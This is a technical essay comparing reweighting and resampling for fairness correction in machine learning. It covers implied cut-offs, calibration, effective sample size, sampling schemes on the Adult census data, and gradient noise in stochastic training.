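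The rule can also be reversed to find the cut-off implied by a group's weights. If the group's positive examples have weight w₁ and its negative examples w₀, the cut-off is w₀ / (w₀ + w₁). In the simulation with the 13.5% minority, reweighing implies cut-offs of about 0.57 for the minority and 0.48 for the majority. A hospital could therefore train an ordinary model, apply these two cut-offs, and reach much the same decisions as with reweighing. The policy would probably meet more resistance if stated this way, because it requires stronger evidence of illness for the group that is ill more often.

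Reweighing derives its cut-offs from the prevalences and does not check whether they close the gap. Because fair training data do not guarantee fair predictions, Zeng and colleagues tune the target. Their algorithm picks a value of t, builds the data set, trains a model and measures the disparity, then adjusts t and repeats until the disparity is close to the limit. The version with weights follows the same steps. They also prove that accuracy falls faster as the limit tightens, so removing the last few points of disparity reduces accuracy the most.

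This assumes that the model may use the group when it makes predictions. If it may not, the best cut-off for a person depends on how likely someone with those characteristics is to belong to each group. A woman whose record looks typical of the male applicants then gets nearly the same cut-off as the men. A different fairness definition, such as a limit on the gap in true positive rates, leads to a different pair of cut-offs and therefore to different cell shares.

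### A target for equalized odds

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, derive a target for equalized odds. They give each example in group a with label y the weight

W(a, y) = (number of examples in group a) / (number of examples in group a with label y)

The positive examples of a group then have the same total weight as its negative ones. Reweighing gives every group the overall rate of positive labels, and FairBalance gives every group a rate of 50%. For the ten job applicants from earlier the two compare as follows:

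| | Reweighing | FairBalance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each hired man | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Weight of the rejected man | 2 | 5 |
| Weight of each hired woman | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight of each rejected woman | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Weighted hiring rate in each group | 60% | 50% |
| Implied cut-off for men | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Implied cut-off for women | 0.31 | 0.40 |

FairBalance's implied cut-off for each group is always that group's rate of positive labels. In the hospital simulation, it would flag minority patients with a risk above 13.5% and majority patients with a risk above 10%. It would miss far fewer cases in both groups but raise many more false alarms.

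The reason for this target is that different rates of positive labels across groups tend to produce different error rates. Yu and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Its false positive rate was around 20% higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was around 20% lower. They attribute this to the training data, in which a higher share of Black defendants had reoffended.

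Their derivation starts from a property of logistic regression. If the model can set the level of its predictions separately for each group, the weighted errors within each group sum to zero at the minimum of the loss. Let c₁ be the average predicted probability among a group's true positives and c₀ the average among its true negatives. Then

(total weight of the positives) × (1 − c₁) = (total weight of the negatives) × c₀

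Equalized odds, measured with these averages, requires c₁ and c₀ to each be the same in every group. The ratio of the two total weights must then also be the same in every group, which reweighing already achieves. A perfect model is an exception to this requirement, because both sides are then zero whatever the weights. FairBalance also sets the ratio to 1, so that c₁ + c₀ = 1 in every group.

The average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, is then zero. This is weaker than equalized odds because the two gaps can cancel, as when one group has a true positive rate 10 points higher and a false positive rate 10 points lower. The guarantee is also limited to average probabilities on the training data, and a cut-off can turn similar averages into very different decisions.

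Yu and colleagues tested the weights with logistic regression on eight data sets, using 30 random splits of each. FairBalance was in the top rank for average odds difference, measured from predicted probabilities, on all eight data sets, and reweighing was on six. Reweighing did better on the gap in true positive rates alone, also measured from probabilities, with six top ranks to FairBalance's four. On US census incomes, the average odds difference in the model's decisions was 0.14 without weights, 0.08 with reweighing and 0.03 with FairBalance. Accuracy was 85% without weights, 84% with reweighing and 81% with FairBalance.

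On data about credit card clients, FairBalance nearly equalized the average probabilities, as the theory predicts, but it lowered accuracy from 81% to 69% and widened the largest gap in true positive rates between groups from 4 percentage points to 17. Reweighing kept accuracy at 81% and reduced that gap to 1 point. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.72 in all three cases. The models ranked the clients about equally well, so FairBalance's lower accuracy and wider gap came from moving the cut-offs. Most clients in these data pay on time, so FairBalance's cut-offs are far above one half.

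The same experiments include Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial examples by interpolating between real ones until all the cells are equally large. A variant of FairBalance has the same target but reaches it by giving every cell the same total weight. On the credit card data, both had an accuracy of 68% and a gap in true positive rates of 16 points. On the census data, both had an accuracy of 81% and an average odds difference of 0.05. Changing the method made almost no difference here, whereas changing the target from reweighing's to FairBalance's had lowered accuracy by 12 points. Because Fair-SMOTE creates new examples instead of copying real ones, this is only indirect evidence about ordinary resampling. Fair-SMOTE took 612 seconds on the credit card data, while weighting took less than one.

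### Searching for a target

Reweighing and FairBalance calculate their weights from cell counts alone. Saini and colleagues instead searched for weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and makes new ones by combining and randomly changing them. Each candidate was a set of weights between 0 and 2, one for each cell. They trained random forests with 1,000 candidates, scored each for predictive performance and for fairness, and kept those with the best trade-offs between the two. For comparison, they also trained 1,000 forests with equal weights and 1,000 with reweighing's weights, changing only the random seed.

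They used two fairness measures. One was the gap in positive predictions, and the other was how far a group's false negative rate departs from the overall rate, scaled by the group's share of positive labels. How often the evolved weights beat both alternatives depended on which pair of measures the search optimised:

| Predictive measure | Fairness measure | Data sets where evolved weights beat both (of 11) |
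|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 |
| AUC | Demographic parity | 7 |
| Accuracy | False negative rates | 2 |
| AUC | False negative rates | 5 |

The comparison favours the search, since 1,000 different weightings will usually offer a wider range of compromises than one weighting repeated 1,000 times. But that advantage can't explain why reweighing did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness measure across the data sets.

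Saini and colleagues suggest that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can reach it by treating people worse. In their example, group A has two members and group B has four. The first model accepts nobody from A and three people from B, a gap of 75 points in acceptance rates. After reweighting, the model still accepts nobody from A but accepts only one person from B, which reduces the gap to 25 points. Accuracy stays at 67% because one of the two people it now rejects was qualified and the other was not.

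A set of evolved weights also defines each cell's share of the total weight, so one could resample the data to match those shares. If the search scored models by the same measure, it would reward the same empty improvements.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed rates, so about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk should turn out to be ill. Changing the shares of the cells disturbs calibration because the model learns the probabilities of the target population and then applies them to real people. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, the formula for the shift gives a prediction of 10.7% for people in the minority whose true risk is 13.5%. FairBalance would give them a prediction of 50%. This matters little if someone uses only the yes-or-no decision, but a doctor who told a patient either number would be misstating the risk.

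Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested resampling on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. They made cases and non-cases equally common by random oversampling, random undersampling, or adding artificial cases. The models ranked patients about as well as they did without resampling, and AUC typically fell by 0.01 or less. But the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. They balanced the labels without regard to groups and did not test reweighting. FairBalance creates the same even split within each group, so it probably distorts predicted probabilities in a similar way.

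In theory, weights and resampling with the same target distort the probabilities equally. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared them on five data sets with random forests and gradient boosting, again balancing only the labels. Liu measured the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted and observed rates across bins of predictions. The error was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with weights, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.186 with random undersampling.

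Liu's conclusion that the harm comes from altering the data, and not merely from rebalancing the objective, seems too strong for oversampling, which differs from weighting by only 0.006. Undersampling is clearly worse. In the most extreme case, a data set with 34 positive examples, it left about 50 examples for training and the error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set, because a balanced random subsample of the same size had an error of 0.397. But drawing that subsample is itself undersampling, so the control can't separate the loss of data from the change in balance.

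Calibration is often easy to restore by fitting a curve from the model's predictions to the observed rates, using examples the model did not train on. Liu used one common version of this, Platt scaling, to reduce the error of models trained with artificial examples from 0.061 to 0.021.

Recalibrating each group separately undoes the fairness correction from reweighing, because reweighing works by shifting each group's log-odds and recalibration removes exactly that shift. If the cut-off stays at 0.5 for everyone, the old disparity returns. Keeping both accurate probabilities and the corrected decisions requires applying group-specific cut-offs to the calibrated model. Andersen and colleagues similarly argue that, for rare diseases, moving the cut-off of a well-calibrated model often achieves the gain in sensitivity that people seek from resampling. But group-specific cut-offs require knowing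 each person's group when the decision is made, and using it may be illegal, whereas weights and resampling need the group only during training.

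## What is lost or gained when weights become one finite sample?

Unlike reweighting, drawing a random sample leaves people out, even when all the weights are equal. If someone draws n examples with replacement from a data set of n, each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so the example never appears with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

If we draw n times with replacement from n equally weighted applicants, the probability that a given applicant is missing from the sample is 35% for ten applicants and approaches 1/e, or 37%, as n grows. With unequal weights that sum to n, an example with weight w is missing with a probability of about e⁻ʷ, which is 51% for a weight of 0.67 and 14% for a weight of 2. Collecting more data does not lower these percentages.

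The US census data that Kamiran and Calders used, usually called Adult, show this at a realistic size. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data cover 16,192 women and 32,650 men, with a gap of 19.45 percentage points in the share of high earners. Since 23.93% of everyone has a high income, according to the *uci census codebook*, about 1,769 of the women and 9,918 of the men do. Reweighing and Uniform Sampling then give:

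| Cell | People | Weight | Draws | People missing from a typical sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income women | 1,769 | 2.19 | 3,874 | 200 |
| High-income men | 9,918 | 0.79 | 7,813 | 4,510 |
| Other women | 14,423 | 0.85 | 12,318 | 6,140 |
| Other men | 22,732 | 1.09 | 24,837 | 7,620 |

About 38% of the people are missing in total, including 200 of the high-income women, whose cell was supposed to more than double.

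Uniform Sampling removes the income gap in every sample, but the make-up of each cell still varies, most of all in the smallest cell. Suppose 10% of the high-income women have a doctorate. Among 3,874 draws, that share has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 3,874), or 0.5 percentage points. If 10% of the men without high incomes also had a doctorate, the standard deviation for them would be 0.2 points. In a data set a hundredth of the size, with 18 high-income women and 39 draws, the standard deviation for the women would be 5 points, so the share with doctorates could easily be 5% in one sample and 15% in the next.

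### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also reduce precision, without any sampling. If n independent values each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance

σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)²

and an ordinary average of m values has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

This m is the effective sample size. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) also derives it by equating two variances, and *FOSSIL* (2025) applies it to a weighted training loss. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change m.

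For the ten applicants the weights sum to 10 and their squares sum to

4 × 0.75² + 1 × 2² + 2 × 1.5² + 3 × 0.67² = 12.08

so the effective sample size is 100 / 12.08, or about 8.3. For Adult the squares sum to about 52,300. The mean squared weight is therefore 1.07, and the effective sample size is 48,842 / 1.07, or about 45,600. Reweighing widens the margin of error by only 3.5%.

The loss is greater for women than for men. If one applies the formula within each sex, as *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) does for treated and untreated groups, the women's effective number falls by 15%, to about 13,800, and the men's by 2%, to about 32,000. Within a single cell all the weights are equal, so the effective number is the head count. A weight of 2.19 gives the high-income women more influence in training, but the data still contain only 1,769 of them.

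The target affects the effective sample size more than one might expect. FairBalance's is about 29,700 on the same data, partly because it has to put half of the women's weight on the 11% who have high incomes.

These figures are rules of thumb. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weighting, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Reweighing violates this assumption because it computes its weights from the outcome. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) criticizes the formula for ignoring both the data values and the quantity being estimated. For example, reweighing makes the weighted income gap between men and women zero in any data set, so the gap has no sampling variance, and one could not predict this from any effective sample size.

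### What the draw adds

Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, analyse resampling in a method that tracks a moving object with many weighted guesses. Their large-sample result is that the variance from resampling adds to the variance from weighting. For n draws with replacement, the added part is about σ²/n. On Adult the total is then

σ²/45,600 + σ²/48,842

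which is the variance of an ordinary average of about 23,600 people. The weights themselves cost 7% of the sample, and turning them into one random sample costs nearly half of what remains. This holds for the average of something fixed in advance, such as the loss of a given model, so it is only a guide to how much the trained models vary.

Drawing more rows reduces the added part. Drawing ten times as many, 488,420 in all, raises the effective number to about 41,700 but also makes the training set ten times as large.

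A better remedy is to make less of the sample random. In residual resampling, each example first receives as many copies as the whole-number part of its weight, so no example with a weight of 1 or more can be left out of the sample. Random draws then fill the remaining places in proportion to the leftover fractions. Among the ten applicants, the rejected man receives two copies and each hired woman one, which fills four places. The remaining six go to the hired men (three), the hired women (one) and the rejected women (two). Preferential Sampling works the same way but fills the remaining places by score instead of at random.

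Douc and colleagues prove that residual resampling never has a higher variance than drawing the whole sample with replacement. In their example, half of the data points have one value and half have another, and the weights raise the first group's share to 60%. The variance of that share is 0.24/n when drawing with replacement and 0.08/n with residual resampling.

On Adult, this keeps all the high-income women but doesn't help the high-income men. Their weight is below 1, so random draws still fill all of their places, and drawing with replacement leaves out 45% of them, as before. Drawing the leftover places without replacement within each cell leaves out only 2,105 high-income men and 2,105 low-income women, which is 8.6% of the data set instead of 38%.

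Systematic resampling lays the examples end to end, giving each a length equal to its weight. It then chooses one random starting point and picks the example there and at every one-unit step after it. An example with a weight of 1.5 gets either one copy or two. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes it as the usual choice in tracking and robotics because of its low variance. But the result depends on the order of the rows. In the example with the 60% share, if the two values alternate, the sample contains either 50% or 100% of the favoured value, however large n is. Shuffling the rows first almost always prevents this.

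### Dropping examples instead of repeating them

Repeated rows can mislead a learner that treats every row as a separate person. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, whose folk theorem links weights to sampling distributions, trained decision trees on samples drawn with replacement and found that they overfitted badly. A tree may create a branch for three rows that all describe the same woman. If the program holds back some rows to decide which branches to prune, those rows may include another copy of hers, which makes the branch appear to work on new data.

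Undersampling avoids copies. The simplest version cuts every cell to the size of the smallest. For Adult, this keeps 1,769 people per cell, or 7,076 in all, and discards 86% of the data. It also changes the target, because half of each sex now has a high income. Weighting the full dataset to that same target would give an effective sample size of about 20,500, almost three times as large.

Rejection sampling can reach any target without repeating anyone. It goes through the data once and keeps example i with probability

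wᵢ / (largest weight)

For the ten applicants, the largest weight is 2. The rejected man always stays, each hired woman stays with probability 0.75, each hired man with probability 0.375, and each rejected woman with probability 0.33. The expected sample size is the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight, which is 10 / 2 = 5 for the applicants and 48,842 / 2.19, or about 22,300, for Adult. If the original examples are independent draws from a population, the kept examples are independent draws from the corrected population, whereas the examples in a sample that contains copies are not.

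The schemes compare as follows on Adult when all of them aim at reweighing's target. The effective numbers for samples with copies come from the formula above, with the number of copies as the weight:

| Method | Rows | Different people | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 48,842 | 48,842 | 45,600 |
| Whole copies, rest drawn without replacement | 48,842 | 44,600 | 41,200 |
| Whole copies, rest drawn with replacement | 48,842 | 38,200 | 31,900 |
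| All draws with replacement | 48,842 | 30,400 | 23,600 |
| Rejection sampling | 22,300 | 22,300 | 22,300 |

Rejection sampling is nearly as precise as drawing with replacement and uses less than half as many rows. It does poorly when one weight is far above the others, because the sample shrinks as the largest weight grows. If a single person had a weight of 100, the expected sample would be about 490 people.

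Zadrozny and colleagues make up for the small size of each rejection sample by drawing many. Their method, costing, trains a model on each sample and averages the models' outputs. On data about whom to contact in mail campaigns, it performed well with decision trees too, and it needed much less computation than the alternatives because each sample was small. On Adult, a single rejection sample leaves out 64% of the high-income men, but ten samples together would leave out only about 1% of them.

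### Averaging several samples

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much individual predictions depend on the training sample. They trained 100 logistic regressions on different resamples of the COMPAS data on American defendants. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another, whose prediction therefore depended on which resample was used.

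They then trained 101 random forests in the same way. For about half of the defendants in the test data, two randomly chosen models agreed less than 70% of the time. At 70% agreement, roughly 18% of the models disagree with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, agreement was close to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Stability was almost the same across racial groups. On Adult, most people's predictions were stable, with agreement above 90%, but men's were less stable than women's. So the group with the smallest cell did not have the least stable predictions, perhaps because more men are near the border between the two income classes.

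Cooper and colleagues used resamples to imitate other data sets that someone might have collected, not to apply fairness weights. A model trained with weights is also sensitive to which people are in the original data, but two analysts who fit the same weighted logistic regression to the same data get the same model. If each draws a sample instead, their models may classify a borderline case differently. In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, averaging models trained on different resamples made predictions more consistent and more accurate. They let the averaged model abstain when its members disagreed too much, which is sensible if a person can decide those cases.

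*A replica analysis of under-bagging* (Takahashi, 2024) derives how fast the effect of the random draw shrinks as more models are averaged. It considers linear classifiers with many input variables, trained on two overlapping clusters of examples, one much larger than the other. Each model learns from all of the smaller cluster and an equally large random sample of the larger one. If the random draw contributes variance v to a single model's prediction, averaging K models reduces that to v/K. Averaging ten models therefore leaves a tenth of this variance and a little under a third of the standard deviation. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from physics, but simulations matched it closely.

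With one undersampled data set, extra examples in the larger cluster made no difference to performance, because undersampling discards them. With averaged undersampling, performance kept improving as the larger cluster grew. Tuned weights performed within roughly 1% of averaging. The usual weights, which give both labels the same total weight, did far worse when the smaller cluster had few examples and the larger one had many. When the clusters overlapped widely, the best weight on the larger cluster was about a tenth of the usual one. So weights set by a formula rather than tuned can perform worse than averaged undersampling when there are few examples relative to the number of input variables, and this problem becomes more serious in models large enough to fit every example.

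### Weights that are already whole numbers

If every weight is a whole number, copying and deleting rows can match the weights exactly, without a random draw. Rounding reweighing's weights to whole numbers does not match them exactly. On the Adult dataset, rounding gives each high-income woman a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, which reduces the income gap only from 19.45 to 10.7 percentage points.

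FairWASP, the method of Xiong and colleagues, finds whole-number weights by moving weight between people. Each person starts with a weight of one, and moving weight from one person to another incurs a penalty that grows with how different the two people are. The method looks for the moves with the smallest total penalty that bring each group's rate of good outcomes within a chosen tolerance of the overall rate. That smallest total is the Wasserstein distance between the original and reweighted data sets.

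The proof replaces the fairness limits with penalties on moving weight, which are lower for moves into a cell that needs more of it. Once the penalties are fixed, each person's unit of weight can be treated separately. Each unit has a single destination with the lowest penalty, which may be the person who already holds it, so splitting the unit would increase the total penalty. Each person's final weight is the number of units they end up with, which is a whole number. Because the problem also allowed fractional weights, no fractional solution is better.

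This assumes that no unit has two equally good destinations. Xiong and colleagues argue that such ties almost never occur in practice, which seems too optimistic. With a tolerance of 5%, the men among the ten applicants may have a weighted hiring rate of up to 61.9%. Moving nine-tenths of a unit from a hired man to the rejected man brings the rate down to that limit. Whole-number weights require moving the full unit, which lowers the rate to 60% and takes more movement than necessary. A fairness limit that is only just met will usually create such a tie. But the number of units that need splitting is at most the number of such limits, so in a large data set splitting affects only a handful of people. In simulated data sets of 100 to 6,400 people, the weights that FairWASP found broke the limits only slightly and required little more movement than a commercial solver's solution.

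The result does not carry over to reweighing because reweighing gives every member of a cell the same weight. If four hired men share a total weight of 3 equally, each gets 0.75. FairWASP may instead keep three of them and drop the one whose weight has the shortest distance to move. Its weights, like those of Preferential Sampling, therefore depend on people's other characteristics.

### Memory and computing time

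Weights take up almost no memory. For the Adult dataset, they add one number per person, or about 0.4 megabytes, and only four numbers if the program looks up each person's cell. A sample can be nearly as compact if the program stores the drawn row numbers instead of copies of the rows. Replacing weights with exact copies takes much more memory. Rounding Adult's weights to two decimals and multiplying them by 100 gives a whole number of copies for each row, which produces a training set of 4.9 million rows.

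If a learner's training time is proportional to the number of rows, training on one rejection sample of Adult takes 46% as long as training on the weighted data, and training on ten takes 4.6 times as long. If training time is proportional to the square of the number of rows, as it is for many methods that compare every pair of examples, one sample takes 21% as long and ten take about twice as long. The ten models can train at the same time on separate machines, but all ten must be kept, and each must run for every prediction.

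Reweighing needs only the counts of the four cells, while FairWASP compares every pair of people, about 2.4 billion pairs for Adult. It saves memory by keeping only each person's closest match in each cell. In speed tests by Xiong and colleagues on up to 12,800 simulated people, FairWASP always finished within five seconds, whereas two commercial solvers exceeded the one-hour limit once there were more than 10,000 people. FairWASP needs to run only once, and the resulting data set can be used to train any number of models, including in programs that do not accept weights.

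## Why does stochastic gradient training tell the two apart?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model in many small steps, each computed from one example or a small random batch. Resampling here means drawing each batch afresh from the target distribution instead of fixing one resampled data set in advance, so no example is permanently left out of training. Reweighting means drawing batches from the original data and multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

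Reweighting and resampling produce the same training steps on average, but the steps from weighted batches usually vary more. This variation can slow training and, with large weights, can make it end at the wrong solution. Even so, people often treat the two as interchangeable in stochastic training, according to *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), which concerns a heart failure algorithm.

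### The same average step, with different scatter

The gradient of a loss shows how fast the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. SGD multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Suppose group j (which may be a cell) makes up a share fⱼ of the data and should make up a share pⱼ, so that its weight is wⱼ = pⱼ / fⱼ. If gⱼ is the average gradient of its members, the expected gradient is

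resampling: p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …

reweighting: f₁ × (p₁/f₁) × g₁ + f₂ × (p₂/f₂) × g₂ + … = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …

Among the ten job applicants, reweighing gives the only rejected man a weight of 2. With resampling, he is drawn one time in five and has an ordinary effect on the model each time. With reweighting, he is drawn one time in ten and has twice the effect. His overall effect is the same on average, but reweighting produces it through rarer, larger updates.

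Squaring shows the difference. Let Gⱼ² be the mean squared length of the gradients in group j. Leaving out the factor η², which both methods share, the mean squared step is

resampling: p₁G₁² + p₂G₂² + …

reweighting: f₁ × (p₁/f₁)² × G₁² + … = (p₁²/f₁)G₁² + (p₂²/f₂)G₂² + …

The gradient variance is the gradient's mean squared length minus the squared length of the average gradient. The average is the same for both methods, so their variances differ by the same amount as their mean squared lengths. Averaging a batch of B independent draws divides both variances by B.

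If the gradients are equally large in every group, the second sum is the first multiplied by p₁²/f₁ + p₂²/f₂ + …, the mean squared weight. This factor is never below 1, because the weights average 1. With reweighing's weights on the Adult census data it is only 1.07, so they add little noise. Weighting a 90/10 data set to an even split gives 2.78.

Gradients are rarely equal, though. Take a model that gives all ten applicants a 60% chance of being hired, the best it can do under reweighing if it knows only their sex. With the log loss, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is the output minus the label, so it is −0.4 for each hired applicant and 0.6 for each rejected one. The mean squared gradient is 0.24 with resampling and 0.30 with reweighting. This increase of 25% is larger than the 21% that the mean squared weight alone would give, because the largest weight belongs to a man whose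 outcome the model predicts badly. This may well be typical of fairness data, because the cells that need large weights contain people who go against the pattern in the records.

### A model that leaves the right answer

An and colleagues showed with two groups that both methods have the same loss, but they also constructed an example in which SGD goes wrong with only one of them. The model has a single parameter θ. Group 1's loss is lowest at θ = −1 and flat above zero, and group 2's is lowest at θ = 1 and flat below zero. The target shares are 40% and 60%, so the correct answer is θ = 1. The shares in the data are 90% and 10%, which gives group 2 a weight of 6. The learning rate is 0.5.

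Near θ = 1, only examples from group 2 have any effect. With resampling they come up in 60% of the steps, and each one halves the distance to the minimum. With reweighting they come up in 10% of the steps. Each then moves θ by three times the distance instead of half of it, so θ lands on the other side, twice as far away as before. On average, one step multiplies the squared distance by

resampling: 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.55

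reweighting: 0.1 × (−2)² + 0.9 × 1² = 1.30

θ settles down if the number is below 1, and small errors grow if it is above 1. The unsquared distance shrinks by the same average factor, 0.7, with both methods. If θ starts at 1.1, successive draws from group 2 take it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. This puts it in group 1's valley, where the weight of only 0.44 keeps the steps small, and it settles at −1.

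For this example, the stability conditions in An and colleagues imply that the learning rate times the weight must not exceed 2. Reweighting is therefore stable at the correct minimum up to a learning rate of 1/3, and resampling up to 2. This roughly matches their simulations, in which resampling lost its advantage at learning rates below 0.4.

The example shows that resampling keeps a model at the right minimum once it is there, but doesn't show that resampling leads it there. The wrong minimum is also stable under resampling, with a factor of 0.70, so a model that starts in that valley stays there. The failure of reweighting also depends on using one example at a time. With two random examples per batch, the factor falls from 1.30 to 0.90. A weighted batch with exactly nine examples from group 1 and one from group 2 has no noise, because all members of a group have the same loss, and every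 step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.7.

The overshooting comes from multiplying the gradient. A weight of 6 is supposed to mean six copies, and six ordinary steps on the same example would halve the distance six times, leaving 1/64 of it. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, pointed out that one step with six times the gradient is different, because the gradient shrinks on the way to the minimum. They worked out the combined effect of a very large number of very small steps for linear models. For squared loss, an example with description x and weight h keeps this fraction of its error:

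e^(−hη‖x‖²)

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared characteristics. In An and colleagues' example this is e⁻³, or 5%, and θ can never overshoot. On four text classification tasks, updates of this kind predicted better and depended less on the exact learning rate. However, they no longer have the same average step as resampling. Near θ = 1 they remove 9.5% of the distance per step on average, instead of 30%.

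### Small learning rates

An and colleagues show that noise can determine where a model ends up even when the learning rate is too small for any single step to overshoot. They use a similar loss with two valleys, this time with straight sides, and treat training as continuous motion. The parameter drifts downhill while random noise pushes it back and forth. In the long run, the parameter spends most of its time where the loss is low and the noise is weak.

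With resampling, the gradient noise has the same variance, 0.24, at both minima, so θ is more likely to be at the deeper one, which is the correct one. With reweighting, the variance is 3.24 at the correct minimum and 0.018 at the wrong one, so the noise eventually pushes θ out of the correct minimum and is then too weak to push it out of the wrong one.

An and colleagues describe this as a problem for data that are far from the target, but in their result a much smaller gap is enough. If group 2 should make up 60% of the data, the wrong minimum becomes the more likely one once the group's actual share falls below about 55%. This result describes long-run behavior, which at a small learning rate may take more steps to appear than anyone trains for, so it is not a warning about ordinary training. In their simulations with 90/10 data, reweighting left the correct minimum at a learning rate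 of 0.12, but at lower rates resampling was no more reliable than reweighting.

### Experiments with banks, houses and a ring

An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data. The first task was to predict which of a bank's clients would open a term deposit. In the data, 4,640 clients did and 36,548 did not, and both corrections aimed for an even split between the two groups. They trained a small neural network for five epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 100. The average AUC over ten runs was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with oversampling.

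The second task was to predict house prices in California from 1,726 expensive and 11,767 cheap districts, again with an even split as the target. Oversampling reduced the mean squared error by 23% compared with no correction. Weighting reduced it by 10% to 13%, depending on the ratio An and colleagues assumed between the groups. The results also varied less from run to run with oversampling.

Gradient noise is probably not the only cause of these gaps. Oversampling the bank data to an even split makes the data set about 1.8 times as large. If an epoch means one pass through the enlarged data, the resampled model took about 1.8 times as many steps, which could matter a lot after only five epochs. The same concern applies to the houses, although 400 epochs give the reweighted model more time to catch up. Both tasks defined groups by the outcome, so neither experiment measured fairness between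 groups of people.

The third experiment comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards for its actions. The program moved left or right around a ring of 32 positions, favouring one direction. An and colleagues used 100,000 of these moves to estimate how much reward a program would collect if it chose each direction half the time. The weighted estimates got worse as the preference for one direction grew, while the resampled ones hardly changed. This experiment is the closest of the three to the theory because it used a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and updated after single moves.

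### Languages of unequal size

Li and colleagues proved that weighting and temperature sampling are equivalent when every step uses all the data. They also compared the two methods with random batches, training a model to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, with 600,000. The variance of the gradient's length across batches was 3.6 times as high under weighting (2.25) as under sampling (0.62).

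The mean squared weight for these two languages is 1.7 at temperature 2, 3.8 at temperature 3 and 8.3 at temperature 5, so a ratio of 3.6 is roughly what the theory predicts. The ratio and the mean squared weight are not directly comparable, because the variance of a gradient's length is not the variance of the gradient. Sampling's lead over weighting in training speed also grew with the temperature, as the theory predicts.

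Sampling also overfitted the scarce language more. When trained on French and Romanian at temperatures 3 and 5, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. Both methods eventually reach the same validation loss, so sampling probably just reaches every stage sooner, including overfitting, and a weighted model would overfit too if it trained for long enough. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) supports this. Worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst) collapsed during long training with both oversampling in batches and weighting the loss, on two data sets with unequal classes, one of celebrity photographs and one of online comments.

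Li and colleagues propose sampling at temperature 5 for the first half of training and then returning to the natural shares. In a larger translation experiment, this raised the score for Hausa, a language with 102,000 sentence pairs, from 41.9 to 47.4 on a standard scale of translation quality. The three languages with the most data averaged 28.1, compared with 28.3 under the natural shares and 26.6 when the temperature stayed at 5. The method would not suit someone correcting for discrimination, because the second half of training uses the uncorrected data.

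These groups are languages, not demographic groups, and the imbalance is extreme. At temperature 5, each Romanian example in the Czech experiment has a weight of 27, while the largest weight under reweighing on Adult is 2.19. Men and women applying for the same jobs also have far more in common than Czech and Romanian sentences do, so a model can learn much about one group from data on the other.

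### When weighting is less noisy

Theorem 2 in Li and colleagues states that the gradient variance under weighting is always at least as large as under sampling. This is not true in general. With a target of 50/50 and data split 90/10, the mean squared step is

resampling: 0.5 G₁² + 0.5 G₂²

reweighting: 0.278 G₁² + 2.5 G₂²

where group 2 is the minority. Reweighting reduces the majority's contribution and raises the minority's, so its total is smaller if the minority's gradients are small enough. The two totals are equal when G₂² is one ninth of G₁², and below that, weighting has less noise. For any two groups, weighting is less noisy exactly when

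w₂G₂² < w₁G₁²

The proof of the theorem does not account for this because it treats the squared gradient as the same for every language and moves it outside the sum. That leaves the mean squared weight, which is never below 1. The proof that the gap grows with temperature relies on the same step. The theorem's conclusion is probably still right for Li and colleagues' own data. With French and Romanian at temperature 5, it would fail only if the mean squared gradient for Romanian were less than about 1/29 of that for French.

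In a fairness problem with a 90/10 split, the minority's gradients would have to be less than a third as long as the majority's. This could happen if the model already predicts the minority very well, or if members of the minority have much smaller values for the features the model uses. It is unlikely when the minority is the group with the most errors.

An and Ying (2021), in *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization*, show that drawing at the target shares can fail in the same way as reweighting. They took the pair of straight-sided valleys and made group 2's loss five times as steep. The target shares were again 40% and 60%, and this time they drew the groups in exactly those shares. With a learning rate of 0.04, θ started near the correct minimum but jumped to the wrong one after a few steps. They then drew group 2 in 88% of the steps, giving its examples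 a weight of 0.68 and those of group 1 a weight of 3.4. The loss was the same as before, but θ stayed near the correct minimum.

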